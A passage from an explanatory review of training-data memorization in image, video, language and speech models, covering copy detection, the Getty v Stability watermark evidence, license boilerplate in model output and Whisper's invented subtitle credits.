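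The next experiment made some of 10,000 LAION pictures five times as likely to appear in training. When these pictures kept their original captions, the similarity score was 0.663. When each repeated picture appeared with up to 20 different computer-written captions, the score was 0.576, lower than the 0.638 for a model trained without duplicates.

The number of exposures explains that last result. The model trained for 100,000 steps on 16 pictures at a time, so even without duplicates it saw each of the 10,000 pictures about 160 times, always with the same caption. When Somepalli and colleagues gave every picture 20 extra captions, the model trained on each pairing only about eight times, and the score fell from 0.638 to 0.420. Repeating a picture therefore does much less harm if its caption varies. But the experiments used small datasets and many passes, so the size of the effect may differ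 in full-scale training.

The same researchers also estimated how often ordinary users get copies. They ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, and compared the outputs with about 40 percent of the training data. About 1.2 percent of the outputs had a similarity score above 0.5, the level at which earlier work had usually found at least a partial copy. Some of these were false matches between images with simple textures, but the search would also have missed any copies from the other 60 percent of the data. Users could get a close match without asking for that picture. For example, a prompt for a "flower made of fire" on a black background produced a close match to a picture of orchids.

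### Copies with a changeable part

Some copies match a training picture except in one area. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls them template verbatims. His main example comes from a carpet seller whose product pictures all show the same furnished room with different carpets. Stable Diffusion reproduces the room almost exactly, but the carpet's colour can change. Many captions are linked to many versions of the room, so the output often doesn't match the training picture paired with the prompt.

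The averaging argument explains this. The furniture and walls are the same in all the pictures with similar captions, so they remain sharp in the average. Only the carpet is blurred, and later steps determine its colour.

Webster found such copies by a shortcut. He noticed that a memorized caption gives a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while an ordinary one gives a blur. He used this to rank the captions of Stable Diffusion's 2 million most duplicated training pictures, generated images from the top candidates, and searched LAION for the closest matches. For template verbatims he masked out the part that varied before measuring the distance. He then tried the prompts that had worked best on other models:

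| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copy of the prompt's own picture | Exact copy of another picture | Template verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The bottom two rows probably understate the copying, because the prompts came from a search of Stable Diffusion 1 and he tried only about 100 of them on Midjourney. Even so, removing duplicates seems to have eliminated most exact copies but left many template verbatims. Each version of the room has few duplicates when whole pictures are compared, but many when the carpet is masked out.

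Template verbatims fall between copies of whole pictures and repeated fragments such as watermarks, where almost everything around the fixed part varies. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research indicating that partial copies are harder to detect and prevent than whole ones.

### Recognizing a memorized prompt

Generating hundreds of images per prompt is too slow for a company that wants to stop copies before users get them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a faster signal in the guidance calculation, which already compares predictions with and without the prompt. They average the size of the difference over the T steps of generation:

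d = (1/T) · Σ ‖noise predicted with the prompt − noise predicted without it‖

The difference d between the two predictions is small for an ordinary prompt, because both start out as blurry averages. It is large for a memorized prompt, because one prediction is a specific picture while the other is still a blur.

The researchers tested this on 500 prompts Webster had found to produce copies and 2,000 others they assumed were not memorized. They set the threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. With one image per prompt and only the first step of generation, it caught 76 percent of the memorized prompts in 0.2 seconds. With four images and the first ten steps, it caught 98 percent. An improved version of the approach Nasr and colleagues had used, which checked whether 16 finished images resembled one another, took about 40 seconds and caught 52 percent. Template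 verbatims tended to have lower values of d than exact copies, since only part of the picture is fixed.

The difference between the two predictions shrinks again if both converge on the memorized picture. But Kim and colleagues show that a small difference late in the process doesn't prove copying, because the predictions can also converge on something else.

Wen and colleagues used d to reduce copying in three ways:

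- They calculated how strongly each word of a prompt affects d. Changing the two most influential words could prevent the copy, while extensive changes to the other words did not. Some of the influential words were trivial, and some were only symbols.
- During generation, software can adjust the numerical form of the prompt until d at the first step falls below a target. This took up to six seconds.
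- During training, software can skip any example whose difference is already above a threshold. This lengthened training by about 10 percent.

They tested the last two on versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 200 pictures with 200 copies each, along with 120,000 other pictures. Both methods reduced copying. For the same reduction, they kept the output closer to the prompt than adding random words did. Stronger settings reduced copying further but made the output match the prompt less closely.

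Shah and colleagues later compared methods on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures. Wen and colleagues' method lowered the average similarity between outputs and their nearest training pictures from 0.378 to 0.208. Altering the captions in training, as Somepalli and colleagues had proposed, lowered it to 0.319. Both methods made image quality somewhat worse. The fix at generation time also doesn't remove what the model has memorized. When Huang, Chen and colleagues applied it to four strongly memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the outputs were still far more similar to one another than outputs from normal prompts were.

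### Copies that prompts do not find

A model may have memorized a picture that no known prompt retrieves. In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) looked for such pictures by having a model restore badly damaged copies. They tested Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a later model from Stability AI, on 10,000 random pictures from LAION.

In the first test, the researchers masked whole faces or large objects that nobody could predict exactly from the rest of the picture. SDXL filled some of the gaps with almost exactly the original pixels, but only when it also received the caption. In the second test, they added heavy noise to the compressed form of each picture and gave no caption. SDXL's best one-step guess at the original was very blurry, but the full denoising process often produced a nearly identical picture. Outputs that scored above 0.95 for similarity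 to a LAION picture were in practice nearly identical to it, and this test produced a much larger share of them than the standard method of generating images from prompts.

This is good evidence that tests based on prompts undercount memorized pictures, although by how much is uncertain. Daras and colleagues acknowledge that a damaged picture gives their method more information about the original than a prompt would. Stability AI has also not disclosed SDXL's training set, so the researchers inferred from the restorations that the pictures were in it. Running the same test on similar photographs taken after SDXL's release would show how much any good model can restore without having memorized them.

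A second experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers fine-tuned one version of SDXL on clean photographs of faces and another on noisy ones, then had both restore the same heavily damaged training photographs. The version trained on clean photographs came closer to the originals. Both versions received the same damaged input, so the difference had to come from training.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that models that take no prompts are even harder to test. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 such models on random halves of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures, and generated about a million images. When they looked for outputs that were very close to a training picture, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many pictures. They then counted an output as a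 copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to the 50 next-closest training pictures. They found 1,280 copied pictures, about 2.5 percent of the training pictures. This method requires access to the training set.

### Newer image and video models

Which pictures a model copies depends partly on chance. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained four small models with the same design and settings on CIFAR-10, and showed each the same 500 pictures about ten times as often as the rest. Only the random choices in training differed. For each model, they picked the four inputs whose outputs varied least, and the other three models gave much more varied outputs for the same inputs. One model may therefore copy a picture that another model trained on identical data does not.

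Some pictures seem easier to memorize than others. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) covers generators that build a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text. The researchers gave each model the first tokens of a training picture, as in the prefix test, and got near-identical copies of 698 pictures from a model called VAR-d30. They also extracted five of these pictures from RAR-XXL, a model with a different design. The researchers suspect that an unusual background in the first tokens is enough to identify the picture. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) later reported that modifying the units most involved in memorization greatly reduced the number of pictures that could be extracted, with little loss of image quality.

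Video generators also copy training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that several open models reproduce clips from WebVid-10M, a widely used training set, and that one of them, ModelScopeT2V, also reproduces still pictures from LAION. As with images, agreement between outputs is a sign of memorization. *VidLeaks* (2026) describes a test that generates several videos from one prompt and measures how consistently the background develops from frame to frame. The results varied less for prompts from training videos than for other prompts.

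*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small addition to the video model CogVideoX-2b on a single clip, such as an octopus waving its tentacles, and left the model's original weights unchanged. At first, different starting noise gave different videos. After some training, the outputs became loose variations on the clip, and eventually the model produced the clip itself from noise it had not encountered in training.

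## Why stock-photo watermarks appear on new pictures

A stock-photo watermark recurs over a different picture each time, unlike the carpet seller's showroom. Much of the public evidence on what a model learns from this repetition comes from *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which both companies ran experiments on the same models.

Stable Diffusion generates what appears to be a Getty watermark, often distorted, because some of its training pictures carried one. How likely this is depends at least on how often the watermark occurs in the training data and on the user's prompt. Smith heard evidence from Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability, who agreed on most technical questions.

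The experts could not say how many watermarked pictures a model must be trained on to reproduce a watermark. They cited a range of 200 to 3,000 duplicates for copies of whole pictures, from the 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, but did not know whether it applies to watermarks. Stability admitted that LAION 2B-en, a web collection of about 2.3 billion captioned pictures, contains about 12.3 million items from Getty, or roughly half a percent. The court had no evidence of how many of these remained after filtering, or of how the number of watermarked training pictures affects the output.

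The experts were also unsure whether a watermark is harder to generate than a memorized picture. The obvious prompt for a memorized picture is its own caption, but a watermark has appeared with many different captions, so it is less clear which prompt will produce it.

### How an overlay becomes a feature of a kind of picture

In training, weights that reflect what a watermark looks like reduce the network's error on every photograph that carries it, whatever the photograph shows. The adjustments for a hundred different photographs change the weights in different directions and partly cancel out, but the adjustments for the watermark add up because they all go in the same direction. A model can therefore learn the watermark even if each photograph appears only once, because the watermark appears in a very large number of them.

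The averaging argument for whole-picture copies also works here. Where a translucent mark covers a photograph, each point is a mixture of the two:

marked point = (1 − m) · x + m · w

Here x is the colour of the photograph, w is the colour of the mark, and m is the mark's opacity, which is zero wherever there is no mark. Suppose that a share q of the pictures that fit a caption carry the mark in the same place, and that the photographs underneath are otherwise typical. The average of all the pictures is

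average = x̄ + q · m · (w − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the photographs without the mark. If the photographs vary, x̄ is a blur, but the second term still has the shape of the watermark. The network's first guess is then a blur with a faint watermark over it. If the photographs are all copies of one picture, x̄ is that picture, and the guess is the whole picture with its mark, as the experts expected.

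Later denoising steps strengthen the faint mark or remove it. At each step, the network works from the partly denoised picture. If that picture contains a trace of the mark, marked training pictures fit it better than unmarked ones, so q rises. Say q starts at 0.2, and the trace is 16 times as likely in a marked picture as in an unmarked one. The odds of a mark rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so q becomes 0.8, and the next guess has a stronger mark. Different starting noise can push q toward zero instead, so one prompt can produce some pictures with a watermark and others without.

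Classifier-free guidance probably makes watermarks more common. Suppose the mark has a strength of 0.2 in the prediction made with the caption and 0.005 in the prediction made without it. A guidance scale of 7.5 raises its strength to 0.005 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.005), or about 1.5 times that of a real watermark. A mark on a fifth of the matching training pictures could then appear on much more than a fifth of the generated ones. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody in the case measured the shares.

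Several things probably contribute to the distortion. Training pictures differ in size and shape, so the mark varies in position and scale, and averaging blurs the letters. The photographer's name under the Getty banner also changes from picture to picture, and small lettering loses detail in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. Smith describes marks ranging from very similar to the originals to a "splodge". The clearest were iStock marks, from Getty's other picture library. She upheld a trade mark claim for identical signs based on two images with iStock marks, but rejected the same claim for the Getty mark.

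### Evidence from video generators

Video researchers have come closer to testing this mechanism directly, because many of them train on WebVid-10M, whose roughly 10 million clips all carry a watermark. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Make Pixels Dance*, report that training on it puts the watermark on every generated video, and *I2V-Adapter* (2023) also calls this inevitable. Zeng and colleagues then added 500,000 clips without a watermark, less than 5 percent of the total. To their surprise, this was enough for their model to generate videos without a watermark, as long as the user's guide pictures had none either.

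A clip's watermark normally stays on screen throughout, so a clean first frame is strong evidence that the rest should be clean too. While every training clip was marked, the model had no examples to learn this from. *SEINE* (2023) describes the reverse case, in which a watermark that appears in a generated video stays for the whole video. Only part of that model's training data had watermarks, and its videos sometimes have them. A watermark in the user's own pictures also affects the frames the model generates between them.

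*Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023) reports an attempt to erase the watermarks in WebVid-10M with software. A model trained on the cleaned clips generated videos with blurry patches where the watermarks used to be. The software had left a blur in the same places across many clips, and the model learned the blur as it would have learned the watermark.

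A model's memory of a watermark can be fairly separate from its other abilities. *AnimateDiff* (2023) added a small module to absorb the look of the video dataset, so that another module could focus on motion. As the first module's influence was reduced from full strength to zero, the watermark faded and the picture quality improved. *VideoBooth* (2023) removed the watermark by adding six blocks just before the network's last layer and training them and that layer on clean video. It reports no loss of generative ability. Most of the original weights stayed the same, so the new blocks probably cancel the watermark before it reaches the output and leave the model's memory of it in place.

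### How the prompt selects a mark

In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, "vector art" in a prompt tended to bring up the iStock mark, and "news photo" the Getty mark. iStock sells a lot of vector art, which is illustration built from mathematical lines and shapes. Brox thought that "news photo" made the Getty mark more likely because Getty's websites have many news photos. In the formula, each phrase narrows the average to a kind of picture for which q is high.

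Users noticed the watermarks within days of the August 2022 release. One asked for vector art of a factory with carbon capture equipment and got four pictures, one with a clear iStock mark and another with a fainter one. Someone else added "trending on ArtStation" (a website for digital artists) to the same prompt and found the logo on only one image. In September, someone warned Stability that prompts with "vector art" would very frequently produce a repeated iStock watermark. In October, a user told Getty about a prompt that produced the mark on well over half of the images.

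A watermark can appear even when the prompt contains no such phrase. Version 2.1 produced the picture of two girls hugging and several of a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom. The user who posted the garden pictures saw something like the Getty stamp on half of the results. Telling the software to avoid "text" still left a faint version of the stamp. Brox accepted that neither prompt had the features he expected to make a watermark more likely.

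### What the two sides' experiments measured

Getty's team wanted to show that the models could produce its marks. Ms Varty, who chose many of the prompts, testified that she was only interested in getting watermarks, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. She took some prompts word for word from Getty captions that were probably in the training data. Farid had ChatGPT reword these captions, and Varty also invented prompts, such as "Vector art spaceship". The table shows how many marked images from each type of prompt Getty relied on in its main experiments:

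| Version | Getty captions | Reworded captions | "News photo" | "Vector art" | Other invented prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SD XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the "vector art" prompts produced iStock marks. The other marked images all had the Getty mark.

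The table shows which versions can produce a mark, but not how often, because it omits the number of attempts. For SD XL and version 1.6, that number was about 2,600, and none produced a mark. Despite its number, version 1.6 came out in November 2023, a year after 2.0. Getty found four marked pictures from these models in additional experiments for another part of its claim. SD XL put a distorted Getty mark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and version 1.6 put one on each of three pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. Two of the four prompts were exact Getty captions, one was a reworded caption, and one ended with the words "Getty Images stock photo".

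Reworded captions still produced the watermark in most of the early versions, which fits the idea that a model associates the mark with a kind of picture. Brox did not expect rewording to make much difference, because the concepts in the text are what matter. Copies of whole pictures seem to depend more on exact wording, since changing two influential words in a memorized prompt can prevent the copy.

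Stability's team ran 1,000 prompts that real users had written for versions 1.1 to 1.4. They generated 4,000 images with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, SD XL 1.0 and 1.6, and none had a watermark. They also ran 525 prompts that customers had typed into Getty's image generator and that matched Getty captions. These produced about 2,100 images per version, and the only possible watermarks were two very distorted marks in a corner of one image.

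Differences between the prompts may explain why the results from the 525 customer prompts seem to conflict with Getty's success with captions. Getty's team used very long news captions with names, places and dates. The customers' prompts only had to match a caption for five words or more, and about half of the matches in the larger set they came from were shorter than ten words. A short, general description may not be specific enough to lead the model to the kinds of pictures that carry the watermark.

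Both experts thought that watermarks probably appeared more often with Getty's prompts than they would in ordinary use. Farid accepted that Getty captions were more likely to produce a watermark because the models had trained on Getty pictures. Ordinary users rarely enter such captions. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of SD XL and version 1.6, only one matched a Getty caption for five words or more, and the match was the unremarkable phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert".

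Stability's 1,000 prompts probably led to an underestimate of how often watermarks appear. Brox agreed, because the database the prompts came from may lean toward artists, who presumably ask for news photographs less often than other users do. The sample was also small. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, 4,000 independent images would include none about two-thirds of the time (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The images in this sample were less informative than independent ones, since images from the same prompt tend to be alike. According to an estimate cited in the case, people made about 2 million images a day through Stability's own services. At a rate of one in 10,000, about 200 of those images would have watermarks each day.

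Neither side's experiments therefore give the probability that an ordinary user will see a watermark. Farid said that measuring it would take many more images per prompt and an enormous range of prompts. Stability had better data, because it had kept more than 243 million images that users had made on its DreamStudio website. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty dropped its request for them. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, a random sample of 100,000 would have contained about ten.

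Smith only had to decide whether at least one British user had probably come across a mark. She found that at least one probably had, for the Getty mark with versions 1.2 to 1.4 and 2.x, and for the iStock mark with versions 1.2 to 1.4 only. She found no evidence that any had come across either mark with SD XL or version 1.6.

### Why filters let marks through

A watermark filter estimates the probability that a picture has a watermark, so that developers can drop the likely cases before training. The court saw no evidence that developers used one in training version 1.1. For version 1.2, they dropped every picture that scored above 50 percent. The experts thought developers probably also used a filter for later versions.

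Watermarks still appeared in version 1.2's pictures for at least two reasons. Its developers continued training from an earlier version instead of starting from random weights, and that version had presumably already learned the marks from unfiltered data. The filter also let some marked pictures through. If its scores were accurate, four in ten of the pictures that scored 40 percent had a watermark, and the filter kept all of them. Even a filter that caught 99 percent of 10 million marked pictures would leave 100,000, far more than the number of copies that can lead a model to memorize a single picture.

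Stability's staff struggled to get rid of watermarks while developing SD XL. In February 2023, one of them wrote that the model still generated clearly visible watermarks, which he expected because "half of the data" had them. In March, someone shared a picture of a steampunk musician with a Getty watermark. A colleague called it a fluke, since the team had removed Getty's pictures, and blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". Removing pictures by source misses copies on other websites. A filter that checks the picture itself can catch those copies, but it also makes mistakes.

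The countermeasures seem to have had side effects. A few days later, staff complained that a development version was adding random furniture to pictures. One of them thought this was related to the "watermark killer", which Smith took to be a filter or other function for preventing watermarks.

Watermarks seem to have largely stopped appearing in new pictures by the time SD XL came out. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter but found no watermarks from ordinary use of the released SD XL or version 1.6. Brox and Smith both inferred that the filtering had improved, although neither knew how many watermarked pictures were left in the data.

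### What a watermark proves

A legible Getty watermark on a generated picture is strong evidence that the model trained on many pictures with that mark, because a network is unlikely to produce the same name and banner by chance. An investigator first has to check whether the user supplied a starting picture that already had the mark. The mark could also come from additional training done to modify the original model. By one estimate cited in the case, people have uploaded as many as tens of thousands of modified versions of Stable Diffusion.

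A watermark in a generated picture does not show where the developer got the training pictures. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, could produce clips with the logos or watermarks of TikTok, the streaming platform Twitch and the National Basketball Association. This suggests that Sora trained on footage with those marks. But people repost TikTok videos on other websites, just as they copy Getty pictures to Pinterest, so the clips do not prove that OpenAI took anything from TikTok itself.

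Some music producers mark their tracks with a tag, a short spoken or sung signature. When UMG Recordings and other record companies sued the music generator Suno in June 2024, they cited recognizable producer tags in its output, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. The companies later got more direct evidence by using audio fingerprinting, which recognizes recordings by their sound, on Suno's training data. In May 2026 they asked to add more than 61,000 recordings to the 560 in the original complaint, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reports.

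The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on an agency's pictures. Stability admitted that the training data for SD XL and version 1.6 included at least one of the sample pictures in Getty's claim, yet Getty's 2,600 main attempts on these models produced no watermarks. A developer can train on an agency's pictures after filtering out the marked ones, or on unmarked copies from the agency's customers.

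A model can reproduce a watermark without having memorized the picture underneath. One generated picture with a Getty watermark showed a steampunk musician holding a glowing lightbulb made of DNA, as the prompt had asked, and Getty probably never sold such a picture. The model had memorized the watermark, or enough of it to produce a recognizable version. To find out whether the rest of a picture is also a copy, an investigator would have to mask out the watermark and search the training data for a match to what remains.

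## Licenses, templates and other boilerplate in model output

Like a stock-photo watermark, a license notice is a repeated fragment that a model can produce in many different contexts. Its wording hardly varies, so once a model has produced the first few words, each further word is nearly certain.

### How a model gets into a standard text

For a notice to appear in an output, the model has to start it and then carry on to the end. If c is the text up to a given point, the probability that a complete notice begins there is

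P(notice) = Σ P(c) · P(start | c) · P(rest | c, start)

where the sum runs over all possible contexts c. For a memorized notice, the last factor is close to 1. The middle factor plays the same part as q, the share of matching pictures that carry a watermark. For a sentence from the middle of a novel, it is high only after the sentence before it, and that context hardly ever arises by itself. For a license, it is moderately high at the top of almost any program.

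Suppose one program in 20 opens with the same license, and a model starts that license equally often when it writes programs from scratch. If the model then gives each of the next 50 tokens of the license a probability of 0.99, about 3 percent of its programs will contain all 50 (0.05 × 0.61). A passage that opens one program in a million should appear in at most about one in a million of the model's programs, even if the model has memorized it perfectly.

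Even a small model can continue a license word for word. Carlini and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models 50 tokens from the Apache and GNU license notices, and all four produced the next 50 tokens exactly, including the smallest, which has 125 million parameters.

In GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot, 473 of 453,780 suggestions matched training code for at least 60 words, according to TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*. GitHub picked out 41 main cases by hand, all of which occurred in at least 10 different files and 35 in more than a hundred. GitHub (2023) later reported that matches almost never occur inside an existing application but are far more common in empty or nearly empty files. In an empty file, the model's best guess is a common opening such as a license, because the file lacks the surrounding code that would usually make something more specific likely.

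### 200,000 outputs checked against the training data

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* examines the effect of context on a larger scale, using three models whose complete training data are public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third Common Pile. The third model is OLMo 3 32B. The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its Danish and its English data, which made four pairs of model and corpus.

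For each pair, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens with each of five kinds of prompt:

- no prompt, apart from the marker that begins every document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers
- a sentence from a source that resembles the training data but is not part of it
- the first 50 tokens of a training document, as in the prefix test

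They discarded any everyday or related sentence that already occurred in the training data. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday sentences. They then searched the whole corpus for the longest stretches that each output shared with it. Short stretches often match by chance, so the table gives the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, not counting loops that repeat one phrase:

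| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish text | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, its web-based corpus | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Models rarely produced long matches when prompted with everyday sentences, but they often produced more with no prompt than with a real training prefix. DFM Decoder, in the second row, is the exception because without a prompt it mostly writes Danish, which seldom matches an English corpus.

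The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs for each pair and kind of prompt, taking outputs that matched in full first and then those with the longest matches. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked the results. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's long matches were licenses and about half were code, with some overlap. OLMo 3 produced mostly coding exercises and other code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers, such as auction notices and summonses to settle an estate.

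Sentence prompts led to other standard texts. After an academic sentence, a model might produce an open-access license notice, and OLMo 3 sometimes produced the cover page of a thesis repository. Everyday sentences led to Bible passages and reading-comprehension exercises.

Even after training prefixes, most matches did not continue the document in the prompt. The models reproduced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs, and most of the other long matches came from different documents. A prompt from one program can lead the model to output a license that thousands of programs share, and a prefix test that checks only the original document will count this output as not memorized.

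Output without a prompt is not a representative sample of the training data. About 82 percent of what OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt looked like code, although code made up only about 7 percent of the tokens in its main training stage. Its later training and the sampling method may have contributed to the difference. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If one opening token is ten times as likely as another, this makes it about 27 times as likely.

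Further training reduced the copying only modestly. DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, produced long matches to the Common Pile in 11.4 percent of outputs when prompted with training prefixes, compared with 13.6 percent for Comma. A third of the new training data came from the Common Pile, which probably helped preserve what Comma had memorized.

### Long matches that occur once in the corpus

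Much of this fits the finding that models reproduce text more often the more it is repeated in training, since the first 50 tokens of a long match usually occurred many times in the training data. But repetition does not explain all of it, because Comma and DFM Decoder also reproduced text that appears to be unique. When the researchers counted only matches whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in the corpus, Comma still produced such a match in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent when prompted with a prefix from the training data. For DFM Decoder and its Danish data, the figures were 4.6 and 3.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

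Text that occurs once in a corpus may still appear several times in training. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a dataset of about 464 billion, so it saw the data more than four times on average. DFM Decoder was trained on about 20 billion tokens of Danish from a collection of about 7 billion, so it saw the data roughly three times.

Many of the unique matches may be templates, like most of the apparent single-exposure cases that Huang and colleagues examined in Pythia. An exact-match search can count two auction notices as unique even if they differ only in a name and a date. Nobody has yet sorted the single-copy matches from Comma and DFM Decoder in the same way, so the share that comes from templates is unknown.

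The result shows that models without a prompt can recite text that doesn't have hundreds of copies in the training data. It doesn't mean that any particular rare passage is likely to appear, because the 6.6 percent covers matches to any of the enormous number of unique passages in Comma's corpus. A single license, by contrast, can account for many outputs.

### Ordinary chat answers

All three models in that study are base models, which continue text and have not been trained further to act as chatbots. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested chat models on ordinary requests. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing a tutorial, a film review or a letter, and gave them to 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. The developers had not disclosed the models' training data,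 so the researchers looked for matches in a 10-terabyte collection of web text instead.

The researchers measured the share of each answer's characters that fell within strings of at least 50 characters found word for word in the collection, discounting text the model could have copied from the prompt. The average ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini to 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because 50 characters is only eight or ten words, much less than the 50 tokens used in the previous study.

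To find out how much overlap is normal, Aerni and colleagues applied the same measure to stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training cutoffs. The median for human writing was zero in all three categories, while the models' medians reached 7.5 percent. But the human average for film reviews was above 7 percent, because a few people had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 came from other websites.

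Overlap varied greatly with the type of task. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap of more than 27 percent, while half of the short stories had none. When the researchers asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for later ones. General news phrasing accounts for the overlap on later events, and the additional overlap on earlier events is probably due to memorization of particular coverage.

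Many of the matching strings were ordinary phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive enough to appear on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues concluded that no sharp line separates idioms from troublesome copying at this length. Long matches are easier to interpret but much rarer. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Of the longest matches from each of nine models, six contained code. One was a 1,024-character passage in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

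Two tests of newer models found little copying from particular sources. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by five chat models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the human-written story paired with each one. It flagged 0.7 percent of 50,672 pairs for sharing an unusual sequence of 13 words. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. The new papers did not reproduce the originals, but the strings shared by the two included a complete reference to a 2016 paper on splitting words into tokens. A much-cited reference is a kind of boilerplate because it recurs in the same form in many papers. Neither test shows that newer models copy less overall, since each compared an output with one source instead of the whole web.

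### Subtitle credits for silent recordings

Speech recognizers produce a similar effect when a recording contains no speech. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, should return an empty transcript for such recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 instead produced words for 61.9 percent of 42 room-noise recordings and 97 percent of 600 music clips. Common invented phrases include "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

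Whisper has a built-in check that discards a transcript if the model assigns a high enough probability that nobody is speaking. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report that, with this check on, large-v3 still produced text for 44.25 percent of 800 clips of environmental sounds. The typical results they list include phrases in the style of subtitle endings.

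Whisper writes transcripts using a language model that receives the sound as an extra input. According to Zolkepli, when the sound provides little evidence of any words, the language model produces text that is likely in general. Silence would then be equivalent to an empty prompt.

A commenter quoted in Healy's *The Sound of Silence* (2025) suggests a more specific cause. Subtitlers often put a copyright notice at the end of a video, where the soundtrack may be only music, applause or silence. A model trained on such videos would learn to associate these sounds with the notice. Both mechanisms could operate, but this one better explains why the phrases so often belong at the end of a video. It also fits the variation between languages. The Romanian transcripts that Healy mentions end with a request to like and subscribe, and the German ones with a thank-you, although silence sounds the same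 in both languages.

OpenAI has not published Whisper's training data, so outsiders can't count how often such lines occur over silence. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that Whisper tended to credit the subtitling community Amara when the input was silent. The developers of Lucie, a French and multilingual language model, therefore removed subtitlers' credits from the video transcripts in their training data. Whisper has also added credits to transcripts of real conversations. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), one of 16 transcripts ended with the German for "Subtitles by", which nobody had said.

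Suppressing the phrases can make a model miss them when people do say them. One version of Whisper, which the Malaysian developer Zolkepli had tuned partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the room-noise clips. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1 percent of recordings of the stock phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for large-v3. Zolkepli's best version, trained on both kinds of recording, wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and correctly transcribed 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases.

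### What boilerplate does to average rates

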